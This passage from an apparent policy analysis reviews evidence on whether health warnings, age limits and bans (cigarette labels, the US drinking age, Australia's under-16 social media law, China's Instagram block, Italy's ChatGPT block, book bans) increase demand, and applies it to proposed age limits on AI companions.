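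Angrier smokers were slightly more likely to try to quit, the opposite of what we would expect if resentment made people defy warnings. Each additional point on the seven-point anger scale went with 4% higher odds of an attempt to quit. That is equivalent to a rise from 45% of smokers to 46%, and the difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Angrier smokers were also more likely to avoid looking at the warnings, for example by covering them up, but 59% of smokers who avoided the warnings went on to try to quit, compared with 36% of those who didn't.

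These figures can't show that anger helps anyone quit, because the smokers weren't assigned to feel angry. Smokers who already worry about their lungs may be both more upset by a picture of a diseased lung and more ready to quit. That worry could hide a small harmful effect of anger. All the smokers had also seen warnings, so the surveys can't show how many would have tried to quit without them.

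A randomised trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues, also from 2016, avoids most of these difficulties. For four weeks, they put labels on the cigarette packets of 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California. Some labels had pictures with text, and others had only text. During the trial, 40% of the smokers with picture labels tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text alone. At the end, 5.7% of the first group and 3.8% of the second had gone at least a week without smoking. Cho and colleagues cite other experiments in which pictures provoked more reactance than text did, so the type of warning that annoys smokers more also seems to get more of them to stop.

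In *Impact of health warning labels on snack selection* (2020), Clarke, Pechey and colleagues measured both annoyance and choice. They asked 4,134 British adults to imagine being at a vending machine and to pick one of twelve snacks, half of them high in calories. Depending on the group, the high-calorie snacks had a warning about cancer, heart disease or diabetes, with or without a picture, and some groups also saw calorie counts on all the snacks. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how annoying they found the same kind of label on a chocolate bar.

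| Label | Annoyance | Chose a high-calorie snack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 59% |
| Calories only | 2.1 | 54% |
| Text warning | 4.2 | 48% |
| Text warning and calories | 3.9 | 44% |
| Picture warning | 4.3 | 37% |
| Picture warning and calories | 4.3 | 38% |

The groups that saw the most annoying labels chose the fewest high-calorie snacks. Annoyance didn't stop the labels from working, but it probably wasn't why they worked, since picture warnings put off many more people than text warnings while being hardly more annoying. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the vending machine also offered six snacks without warnings. People who want to talk to an AI companion may have a harder time finding a substitute.

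The experiment also did not show how long the effect would last. In *Effect of health warning labels on motivation towards energy-dense snack foods*, Ventsel, Pechey and colleagues (2022) found that labels reduced people's motivation to have snacks only while the labels were there. In the first of their two experiments, 90 adults repeatedly saw pictures of chocolate bars with health warnings, with unpleasant but irrelevant pictures such as dead animals, or with no label. They then saw the same bars without labels and could take a real snack. Of the 30 who had seen health warnings, 16 took a chocolate bar, compared with 18 of the 30 who had seen no labels, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

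The warnings therefore had little lasting effect, and there was little sign that people wanted the chocolate more once the warning was gone, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest rebound. By analogy, a break reminder may affect a teenager only while it is on her screen, in which case its frequency would matter more than its wording.

### When labels seem to backfire

An apparent backfire at a Welsh hospital shows how hard it is to interpret a single result. In *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines*, Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues (2024) tested labels on the healthier products in two vending machines over 90 days. Every six days, they randomly assigned each machine no labels, labels reading "lighter choices", or the same labels with the name and logo of the National Health Service. The labels endorsed the healthier products and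 did not warn against the others.

The labels made no overall difference across 10,734 sales. But card sales from the emergency department machine, one of four combinations of machine and payment method, rose while the health service's labels were up, with the largest rise in unhealthy snacks. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people irritated by waiting hours for a doctor may have taken it out on the health service by ignoring its advice. They also suggest that the labels may have made the healthier snacks sound less tasty, or that just seeing healthy options may have let people feel they had done enough for their health.

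Chance is at least as plausible an explanation as defiance, because the researchers looked for an effect in four combinations. If patients paying by card were acting out of defiance, those paying in cash should have done the same, but cash sales did not change in the same way. Each machine had each type of label for only five periods of six days, so a couple of busy weeks could have raised the figures.

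Trigger warnings are a better example of labels that fail to keep people away. They alert people to distressing material, such as an account of a sexual assault, so that they can prepare for it or avoid it. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of experiments found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand but no less upset by the material itself. Most people did not use the warnings to avoid the material, and in some circumstances the warnings made people more likely to look.

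Reactance is an unlikely explanation, because a trigger warning leaves the decision to the reader and usually sounds considerate. Curiosity about the content fits better. Warnings on cigarettes and snacks may work differently because they give people a reason to stop, such as cancer, while a trigger warning mostly describes what comes next. A notice that a companion "may discuss mature themes" is closer to a trigger warning than to a cigarette warning, and it could attract a curious thirteen-year-old.

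## Do age limits raise use among the young?

An age limit makes it illegal to supply young people with something they may want, which is much closer than a warning label to what Brehm meant by eliminating a freedom. Economists have studied the American drinking age enough to estimate roughly how much it changes drinking. Australia's minimum age for social media accounts took effect only a year ago, and the evidence on it is much weaker. But the Australian limit is more like one on AI companions, because software rather than a shop assistant has to check who is old enough.

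### Did the drinking age make students drink?

From July 1987, every American state had to have a minimum age of 21 for buying alcohol. Engs and Hanson (1988), in *Testing Reactance Theory with a Nationwide Sample of College Students*, predicted that this would provoke younger students, because drinking had long been part of college life for students of every age. They surveyed 3,375 students at 56 universities during the 1987–88 academic year.

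Of the students under 21, 81% drank at least once a year and 24% drank heavily, meaning six or more drinks at a sitting more than once a week. Of those aged 21 or over, 75% drank and 15% drank heavily. Engs and Hanson concluded that the results supported reactance theory, and warned colleges that reminding students of the law would probably make them more rebellious. They also published the claim in a 1989 article, and psychologists still cite it as an example of a boomerang effect.

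However, each student answered only once, after the law had changed. The survey therefore compared younger students with older ones, who differ in many ways besides whether they can legally buy alcohol. A nineteen-year-old may drink more than a twenty-three-year-old because she has just left home, or because she has fewer early mornings. Engs and Hanson themselves offered this kind of explanation for why 57% of the younger drinkers had vomited from drinking, compared with 40% of the older ones. They suggested that the younger students had not yet learned their limit.

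A better test is whether students' drinking rose when the law changed. Engs and Hanson could check this because they had surveyed students at the same 56 colleges in 1982–83 and 1984–85. In a separate paper, they reported few changes in drinking patterns or problems that they could attribute to the higher drinking age. This gives little support for a boomerang effect, but also little sign that the law reduced student drinking.

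### Just before and just after a birthday

Comparing younger and older students would be much fairer if they were almost the same age. Someone aged 20 years and 11 months is very similar to someone aged 21 years and one month, except that only the older one can legally buy a drink. Economists use this similarity in a method called regression discontinuity. They plot drinking against age, fit one line to people below 21 and another to people above, and measure the gap between the lines at age 21. Growing up may change drinking gradually, but it shouldn't cause a sudden jump at 21.

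Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that the number of days on which people drank jumped by 21% at age 21. The age limit therefore reduces drinking days by about 17% among people close to their 21st birthday, for example from about six days a month to five. If forbidding alcohol made it so attractive that people drank more, drinking should fall when they turn 21.

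People under 21 might hide illegal drinking from a survey, which would make the jump in drinking at 21 look larger than it is. Death rates don't depend on self-reports, and Carpenter and Dobkin found that the death rate also jumped at 21, by 9%. The working-paper version of *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* gives increases of 14% in deaths from motor accidents, 15% in suicides, and 30% in alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths.

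Later data are mostly consistent with this. *Alcohol-Induced Deaths and the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (DeSimone, 2017) used American figures for 2007 to 2015 and found that deaths caused directly by alcohol rose by 30–50% at age 21. There was no comparable jump at other ages or in other leading causes of death. But in a separate presentation of the research, DeSimone reports that the jump in suicides has shrunk substantially since the financial crisis and was always due to gun suicides.

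The jump could itself be a forbidden-fruit effect. People who have waited years for a legal drink may drink more than they would have if nobody had made them wait, just as the preschoolers in Fisher and Birch's experiment ate more of a snack once they were allowed to. Some of the jump probably comes from birthday parties. But DeSimone compared whole years of age, so a single week of celebrations could raise the year's death rate by 30–50% only if the rate that week were about 17 to 27 times the usual one. Regression discontinuity can't rule out a longer rebound, though, so the 17% may overstate how much the limit reduces drinking over a lifetime.

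The effects of the drinking age seem to be larger among men. Fletcher applied the same method to drunk driving, violence and sexual behaviour, and found relatively large effects of legal access, concentrated in men. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman's *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* found that the drinking age in Canada substantially reduced extreme drinking among young men but not young women, and saved many more men's lives than women's. In the experiments on toys and media labels, boys seemed more attracted to forbidden things than girls did. If young men also find alcohol more tempting because it is forbidden, the difficulty of getting it outweighs that added temptation.

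None of these studies measured whether the law made people under 21 want alcohol more. It may have done so even if they drank less, like the children in the Pip example who wanted the app but couldn't get past the face scan. A comparison at 21 also provides little evidence about fourteen-year-olds, who are years from being able to buy alcohol and mostly depend on older people to get it for them.

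The drinking age is also an old law. Nobody who has turned 21 in recent decades remembers being free to buy alcohol at 18, so by Brehm's account they had little freedom to defend. Reactance should be much stronger when a government takes away something that teenagers already use, as Australia did in December 2025.

### Australia's under-16 limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator considered that the law covered ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. The law does not penalise children or their parents, and children may still watch anything a platform shows without a login. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The government announced plans in June 2026 to double the maximum, according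 to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

In July 2026, ministers compared the limit to the drinking age when defending it against evidence that most teenagers were still online, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). That evidence came from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before or around the start of the law with those they gave about three months after it began.

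| | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

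The number of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the number using a restricted platform fell by only about a twentieth. Of all the children surveyed, 13% had an account before the law but not afterwards, and most of these had still used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. They might have watched YouTube without logging in or used a brother's phone. About three in five children used social media at least daily in both surveys.

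A boomerang effect would show up most clearly among children who had no account before the law and opened one afterwards. About 5% of the children did this, even though the law forbade platforms to let them have accounts. That is roughly one in ten of those who had started without one. We can't tell whether 5% is high or low without figures from an ordinary summer, because children aged 10 to 15 regularly open accounts as they get older. Far more children stopped having an account. About a quarter of those who had one before the law had none three months later.

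### Did children want social media more?

The eSafety Commissioner did not ask children how much they wanted to use social media. The closest question was whether children without it were missing out, and the share who thought so fell by seven percentage points. At first sight, this is the opposite of a forbidden-fruit effect. One teenager felt less left out "because more of my friends don't have social media now".

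This suggests that the question measured what children thought their friends were doing at least as much as what they wanted themselves. Fewer children believed that most others their age used social media, so a child could feel less left out without it while wanting it just as much as before.

The timing of the first survey also makes the fall hard to interpret. In the research that Schumpe and Leander cite, people reacted most strongly just before a restriction took effect. Interviewers questioned the Australian children in November and December 2025, when more than nine in ten already knew about the law. If reactance had already raised the figure to 43.3%, part of the later fall could have happened because the reactance wore off. A survey from before the government proposed the law would have been a better baseline.

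Some children described something very like reactance. One, aged 13 to 15, felt closely monitored and untrusted. Another found the law "unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out". But fewer than one in ten children wrote about losing freedom or control when asked in an open question what the law had been like for them. Before the law began, 44% of the children expected it to affect them badly. Three months after, 20% thought it had, and 65% thought it had made no difference to them.

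Parents may have found it easier to refuse their children social media. The share who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds argued with their children about social media slightly less often. One parent who had never allowed it wrote that the law made "saying no so much easier". An age limit on AI companions could help parents in the same way, even if companies enforced it badly.

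### A rule that platforms barely applied

The children's answers about how they had kept their profiles explain why so little changed. They could give more than one reason. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% said their account already listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. More deliberate methods were less common. About 12% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity card, 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a phone appear to be in another country.

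The drinking age would also look ineffective if half the bars in the country never asked for identification, so Australia's first three months can't show how much a well-enforced limit would reduce use. The eSafety Commissioner takes this view and blames the platforms for not checking ages effectively. The Commissioner is responsible for the law and has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but it fits the children's answers.

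The same weakness makes Australia a poor test of the backfire view, though a better one than the regulator's explanation implies. Brehm expected a mere threat to a freedom to make it more attractive, so reactance could occur even if teenagers kept their accounts. Australian teenagers had heard for a year that the government was going to take their accounts away. If that threat had made many of them much keener on social media, we would expect at least some sign of it in how often they used it, since most could still log in whenever they liked, but there was none.

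People who expect restrictions to backfire can answer that the threat turned out to be empty. A teenager who kept her account after the law took effect learned that she could still use it, and she may have stopped worrying about losing it. Schumpe and Leander's explanation of reactance also implies that a trivial barrier provokes little of it. On that view, better enforcement could provoke the reaction that didn't appear in the first three months. The results count against the idea that announcing a ban is enough to send children rushing to what is banned, but they can't settle what happens when a ban starts to work.

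The law is also too unsettled to test rationalization, because people in the experiments by Laurin and colleagues came to accept a restriction only when it was certain. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court, and The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that a government lawyer was still defending it there in November 2026. Teenagers who follow the news therefore have reason to hope the restriction will end.

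### Sixteenth birthdays

The Australian law lets researchers use the same method as the drinking-age studies. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, recruited 436 adolescents before the law took effect and questioned 408 of them again about three months after it began. They looked for a jump in social media use at age 16.

The researchers found no clear jump, but their sample was so small that they could hardly have detected one. Only people close to 16 are useful for the comparison, which left 49 participants just below that age and 38 just above it. The estimated difference in daily use was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. That range includes an almost complete end to daily use, no effect, and a very large increase. The researchers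 had planned for a sample that could detect a difference of 45 percentage points, but even a very successful law might not produce a difference that large.

A sixteenth birthday is also a worse dividing line than a twenty-first. At 16, Australians can start learning to drive, in most states they reach the age of consent, and some leave school, any of which could change how much time they spend on their phones. The participants just above and just below 16 also differed in socioeconomic status, and Barnes and colleagues doubt whether comparing them can support conclusions about cause and effect. The lack of a detectable jump at 16 is therefore not evidence that the law failed.

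The study's simpler figures are more useful, because they include older teenagers, whom the law doesn't cover. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group's use would otherwise have risen as much as the older group's, the law reduced it by about 18 percentage points.

The 18-point estimate for social media in general is probably too high. On the restricted platforms alone, daily use fell from 77% to 65% among 14- and 15-year-olds and from 89% to 85% among the older group, so the fall was only about eight points larger among the younger group. The law should have had a larger effect on the platforms it covers than on social media in general, so chance and careless answers must account for some of the difference between the two estimates. Both comparisons still suggest a fall in use, so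 neither supports a boomerang effect.

More than 85% of participants under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week, most of them through their own accounts. The age check they reported most often was a question about their age. Between 15% and 19% of those still using the platforms had a fake account, and 29% of the 12- and 13-year-olds used someone else's account. Britain's age checks on pornography sites were much more effective. Barnes and colleagues note that access fell by 30–50% after those checks began.

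### Did they turn to chatbots instead?

The two surveys give little sign that limiting social media pushes teenagers towards AI companions. The eSafety Commissioner found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23–40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the law began, and 8–12% said they had spent more.

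The second result is too odd to take literally, though it appears to favour the law. Only 8% of the Australian children whom Herbert and colleagues questioned at about the same time had ever used a product marketed as a companion, so a much larger share can't have cut down on one. Many of the adolescents were presumably thinking of ChatGPT, or ticked "less" because they didn't use companions at all. The range also includes people aged 16 and over, who were still allowed social media accounts. And participants had to remember how their habits had changed, which people do badly.

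The regulator's question about frequency is a better measure, because the regulator asked the same children in the same words before and after. The question covers both homework help and friendship, though, so a small rise in the use of companions could be hidden by the much larger use of chatbots for homework. Chatbot use was probably also growing for other reasons. The safest conclusion is that there was no large move from social media to chatbots during the first three months, when most children still had little reason to move.

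Children did use some other services more. The share messaging at least daily rose by 12 percentage points, and slightly more played online games every day. The share using Pinterest, which the regulator did not count among the restricted platforms, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using the photo-sharing app BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. But Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although the law applies to Reddit. One parent said her daughter had swapped phone numbers with friends before the limit began and set up a WhatsApp group. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, many more adolescents also said they messaged more than said they messaged less.

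Instagram users can easily switch to messaging because they can reach the same friends there, but a user attached to one character on Pip has no such substitute.

### What the surveys could have missed

All the surveys depend on what children chose to admit. Before the law, 23.3% of parents whose child had used social media in the past four weeks didn't know about it. Three months after the law began, the figure was 33.3%. Among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, it reached 49.1%. One parent wrote that a child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs".

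Some of these parents may have assumed that the law had worked. The eSafety Commissioner also suggests that parents had paid unusually close attention in the weeks before the law, when it was constantly in the news. But children who hide accounts from their parents may also hide them from researchers, which would make the fall in accounts look larger than it was. This concealment could also mask a boomerang effect, if the most defiant children were the ones who lied.

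Some participants in the study by Barnes and colleagues sent screenshots of the time their phones had recorded, and these agreed with what they had said about their use. This is somewhat reassuring, but teenagers willing to send screenshots may have had less reason to misreport their use. The regulator's wider evaluation also includes software that tracks smartphone use, which should help, at least for children who use their own phones.

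The regulator's survey also had no comparison group. Its first interviews were at the end of the Australian school year and the start of the summer holidays, and its second were during term, so some of the rise in messaging may have come from children seeing their classmates again. The children were also several months older by the second survey, and older children use social media more, so their use would probably have risen slightly without the law. In that case, the law reduced use by more than the measured 4.4 percentage points.

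Boys reported using social media less often after the law began, while girls used it as often as before and sent messages more. The early experiments suggested that boys would be more defiant. But boys and girls use different platforms for different purposes, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that boys react more strongly to restrictions.

### Later results

Little had changed by mid-2026. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by the market research company Pureprofile in which 78% of under-16s still had access to social media about six months after the law began. Only 31% had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. Scans had therefore correctly identified only about one child in six as too young.

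A study published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December 2026 uses an earlier baseline, from February 2024, before parliament passed the law. Researchers at James Cook University and Deakin University questioned 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 and compared them with a different group questioned in 2024. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 of the teenagers had lost an account, and 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was about the same as the earlier group's.

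The 2024 baseline matters because it avoids the weeks when anger about the coming law should have been greatest. If the law had caused a large and lasting boomerang effect, the 2026 group should have used social media more than the 2024 group, and they did not. But the study is small, and many other things could have raised or lowered teenagers' use over more than two years.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said on 6 December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to Australians under 16 since the law took effect, according to The Straits Times. Most teenagers could still be online, because the figure counts accounts rather than children, and a child who opens a new account each time Meta removes one can be counted repeatedly. Among children who had an account before the law, 34.7% told the regulator that a platform had shut one down, but only about a quarter no longer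 had any.

Social media was already a habit for most Australian children when the law arrived. Barnes and colleagues suggest that such a law may work better for children under eight, who have not yet started, than for teenagers who have to stop. AI companions are at an earlier stage. Only 4% of the children surveyed by Herbert and colleagues had used a companion product in the past four weeks, compared with about 86% who had used a restricted social media platform before the limit. An age limit on companions would therefore mostly affect children with no habit to break. But some of them might first hear of companions from news of the limit, which was very unlikely with YouTube.

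The regulator questioned children again in June and July 2026 and scheduled another round for November and December. Barnes and colleagues planned their own twelve-month survey for December. The regulator intends to use larger samples to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. If losing an account makes social media more attractive, the children who lost theirs should feel more strongly that they are missing out. But they may feel this because they really are missing out, since many of their friends will still be on Snapchat, so the researchers would need to ask separately how much the children want to go back.

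## Do bans and blocks increase demand?

Most Australian teenagers kept their social media accounts after the law changed, so Australia's experience can't yet show what happens when a government actually takes something away. Other authorities have cut off access abruptly. China blocked Instagram overnight, Italy's privacy regulator cut off ChatGPT, and American school districts took books off library shelves. Each time, researchers recorded a rise in activity such as downloads, searches or loans, but a rise like this doesn't necessarily mean the ban backfired. Only the rise after the book removals involved the banned thing itself.

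### Instagram in China

On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. People there could still reach it with a VPN. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone still posting from there after the block must have found a way around it.

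The block cut the number of people in this sample who posted on Instagram each day by 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376, and attracted no visible wave of new users. Hobbs and Roberts conclude that there was no Streisand effect, which is a rise in interest in something because someone tried to suppress it.

But 53% is a large share of users to keep, given earlier estimates that only 3–15% of Chinese internet users evaded censorship at all. One VPN app rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in a single day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, although this relies on guesses about how many users tag their posts with a location.

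The users who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left. Hobbs and Roberts take this as a sign that they stayed out of habit. But Brehm would also have expected the people who valued Instagram most to feel the most reactance, so this comparison can't show whether habit or reactance kept them there.

What people did with their new VPNs looks much more like replacing a lost pastime than defying a government. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, but new accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day Instagram was blocked. Almost 80% of the accounts that the newcomers first followed belonged to people in entertainment, the arts or sport. One newcomer said they had wanted something else to use after losing Instagram, and were pleased to find Justin Bieber. Only 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics,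 compared with 3% among established users.

Twitter made up for only a small part of the loss. The researchers roughly estimate that about 160,000 people tweeted from mainland China on an ordinary day, and that the number rose by about 30% on the day of the block. That is about 48,000 more people, while roughly half a million fewer posted on Instagram each day. Many of the newcomers could probably still use Instagram, since they needed a VPN to join Twitter. The people who gave up Instagram may have moved to Chinese services such as WeChat or just posted less, but Hobbs and Roberts did not measure this.

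The block did backfire in another way. A VPN bought for Instagram also gave users access to everything else China had blocked, which Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown that long-standing VPN users had presumably already read. By their second day on Twitter, the newcomers mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as other users did.

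Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, nothing replaces what people lost, and people are unlikely to be punished for evading it. A teenager who suddenly loses a character she has talked to for a year on Pip would meet all three conditions. Once she had learned to get past one age check, she could use the same trick on services that are much worse for her. The ban would then have harmed her even if it never made her want Pip more.

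Many Americans also evaded Prohibition, but drinking still fell. Hobbs and Roberts cite an estimate that Americans drank 60–70% as much alcohol during Prohibition as before it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, two months after it had acted against Replika. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

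Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that people evaded the block, using data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above this estimate on the first working day, on a 0–100 index, and averaged 21 points above it over the whole working week. Use of a harder-to-detect version of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%, while use of the standard version hardly changed.

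The extra searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this happened because people had found a way back to ChatGPT. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, but searches would also have faded if people had given up or switched to another chatbot. The researchers had no data on how much Italians used ChatGPT. Their results show that some people tried to keep their access to it, but not whether the block made anyone want it more.

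Later analysis did not support the same paper's finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about half during the first two working days, a drop that would suggest they badly missed ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the earlier analysis with one of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries, and found no clear overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers got slightly more done for a couple of days. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, so many may have lost less than the headlines implied. The later paper also calls the evidence of evasion "tentative".

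### Age checks on pornography sites

Britain's age checks on pornography sites are closer to what lawmakers plan for AI companions, because adults can still use the sites if they prove their age. Besides the 30–50% fall in access, Barnes and colleagues cite a surge in British VPN subscriptions, in some cases by more than 1,000%, which seems to conflict with that fall.

Both figures can be right. For example, a town might have 1,000 people who visit a pornography site every week and ten others who have a VPN for work. The site then starts checking ages.

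| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the site openly | 1,000 | 600 |
| Visit the site through a VPN | 0 | 100 |
| Former visitors who have stopped | 0 | 300 |
| People in the town with a VPN | 10 | 110 |

The number of people with a VPN has risen by 1,000%, but the number visiting the site has fallen by 30%. The site's own records would show a 40% fall, because visitors using a VPN appear to be abroad. The British figure of 30–50% may therefore overstate the real fall if it counts only visits from British addresses.

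Searches for a way around a block nearly always rise after it begins, because hardly anyone needed one before. But people who get around it are usually just continuing what they already did. Total use can exceed its old level only if the ban brings in new users or existing users spend more time on the service, and counts of searches or VPN subscriptions measure neither. Some people who search will also fail to get around the block or lose interest, and others will be journalists covering the ban.

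Other events can also lead people to seek out VPNs. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (2022) that evasion also rose with the pandemic. A rise that starts on the day of a block is better evidence that the block caused it than a rise that builds over several months. The timing helped Hobbs and Roberts rule out the Hong Kong protests as the reason people joined Twitter, since the protests had begun three days before the jump. Twitter use also stayed flat in Hong Kong, where people could still use Instagram.

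The British figures also don't show whether the visitors who stopped had switched to sites that ignore the law. In the imaginary town, if 200 of the 300 had switched, the number of people watching pornography would have fallen by only 10%. Measuring this switching would require data on every site people might move to, including obscure ones.

The other gap is that the checks apply to adults too. Many adults who could pass a check would rather not show their face or passport to a pornography site, so a large fall in visits might include very few children. The same could happen with AI companions under New York's law or the GUARD Act, which would make adults prove their age before a conversation that may be almost as private. A fall in total use would then be poor evidence that the law was protecting children.

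The British figures also don't show that children would be the ones buying VPNs. In the Australian study, Barnes and colleagues found that only 2–3% of under-16s who were still using restricted platforms said they had used a VPN or something similar. Most of these children didn't need one because they still had their own accounts.

### News that students could have read

Young people in China have grown up with the country's older blocks. If forbidding something makes it attractive for as long as the ban lasts, Chinese students should be eager to read foreign news.

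In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free tools for getting past the censors for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of this group to visit Western news sites. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students visited.

Chen and Yang found that nearly half the students given free access to a tool for reaching blocked websites never used it. Among those who did, almost none spent any time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers had encouraged them to. Cost can't have been the main obstacle before the experiment, since similar tools were free or cost up to 25 dollars a month.

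This result counts against commodity theory, which predicts that people will value a useful thing more while it is hard to get. Reactance theory explains the result better, because students who had never felt free to read the *New York Times* had no freedom to defend. But every student had lived with censorship, so the experiment can't show how many would have read foreign news if nobody had ever blocked it. Foreign news is also an acquired taste. A chatbot that flirts is easier to enjoy right away, so children who grow up with an age limit on one may well be more curious about it than these students were about foreign news.

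Students who had been encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and came to trust it more. By the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of something they had never tried, and think fear of the government is unlikely to explain the earlier lack of interest.

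This gives some support to Bernstein's argument for acting before children start using AI companions, since a twelve-year-old who tries one for a few months might go to some trouble to keep it. It also shows how a ban could backfire without reactance, by leading a child to try a companion she then likes. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to open up information in China "need to tell people where to look", and children would learn where to look from news coverage of a chatbot ban.

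### Banned books

American book bans are a case in which many people learn where to find the restricted material. Since 2021, campaigners and officials have persuaded many school districts and some public libraries to remove books, often ones about race, gender or sexuality. Each ban covers only one district or library, so anyone who reads about it can usually get the book somewhere else.

*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used lending figures for 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022 to compare the 25 titles that libraries banned most often with 349 other books with similar earlier borrowing rates. In the six months after a title's first ban, its loans rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books. Loans of the two groups had moved in parallel before the bans, which makes it less likely that the banned titles were already becoming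 popular. The banned titles also rose in Amazon's sales rankings.

This is the clearest case here of demand growing after a ban, but it is an exception even among banned books. Of the 468 banned titles in the data, the 443 outside the top 25 gained only about 1%, which could easily be due to chance. Libraries had mostly removed those books in large batches, so each got less attention.

Attention also mattered within the top 25. Loans of the titles more visible on Twitter rose by about 25%, while loans of the less visible ones showed no clear increase. The whole increase came from books by less experienced authors. This fits a publicity explanation well, because most readers had never heard of these authors, whereas a famous novelist gains little from another mention in the news.

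The Twitter result is slightly weaker than it looks because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measured visibility over the whole period, including the months after the bans. Some titles may have been visible because people were reading and discussing them. The researchers did check that tweets about the banned books had not begun to rise before the bans. Librarians could also have contributed by buying more copies or putting banned books on display.

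Loans of the banned books rose by about 11% even in states where no library had banned any of them. In Seattle, where Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could identify loans to children, children borrowed the banned titles about 19% more than the comparison books after bans in other states. The increase came mostly from children who had not recently borrowed anything about race or gender identity. These children had not lost access to the books. Some may have been angry on behalf of children elsewhere, but many had probably heard of the books for the first time.

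The biggest limitation is that the figures cover whole states, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see what happened at the schools and libraries that removed the books. Children there may have read them less, as the campaigners wanted, while children elsewhere read them more. The researchers also warn that their results don't show what a nationwide ban would do, when no library in the next town would still have the book.

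A state law on AI companions would be somewhere in between. A fourteen-year-old in Ohio could read about New York's law and download a companion. If so, some of the backfire from New York's law would happen in Ohio, where people evaluating the law wouldn't think to look. The effect might still be small, because New York's law covers features of chatbots in general rather than singling out one obscure app, as a school board does with a novel it bans.

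### Publicity, habit or reactance?

Demand can rise after a ban for at least three reasons, each of which leaves different evidence. People may learn from news of the ban that the product exists. Regular users may look for a way to keep using it or for a substitute. Or people may want it more because it is forbidden, which is reactance. Only reactance supports the claim that forbidding AI companions makes them more appealing.

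| | Publicity | Habit | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Mostly people who had not heard of it | Regular users | People who felt free to use it, including some who never had |
| Where | Wherever the news reaches | Where the ban applies | Mostly where the ban applies |
| If nobody reports the ban | No response | Users still look for it | Only people who notice the ban respond |
| If the service breaks down instead | A response only if the breakdown is news | Users look for it just as hard | A weaker response |
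| Could use exceed its old level? | Yes | No, unless users overdo it once they get it back | Yes |

By these tests, the response to the Instagram block looks mostly like habit. Use fell, heavy users were the most likely to stay, and many people looked for something similar. The response to Italy's ChatGPT block also fits habit, but a few days of searches for VPNs would fit almost any explanation.

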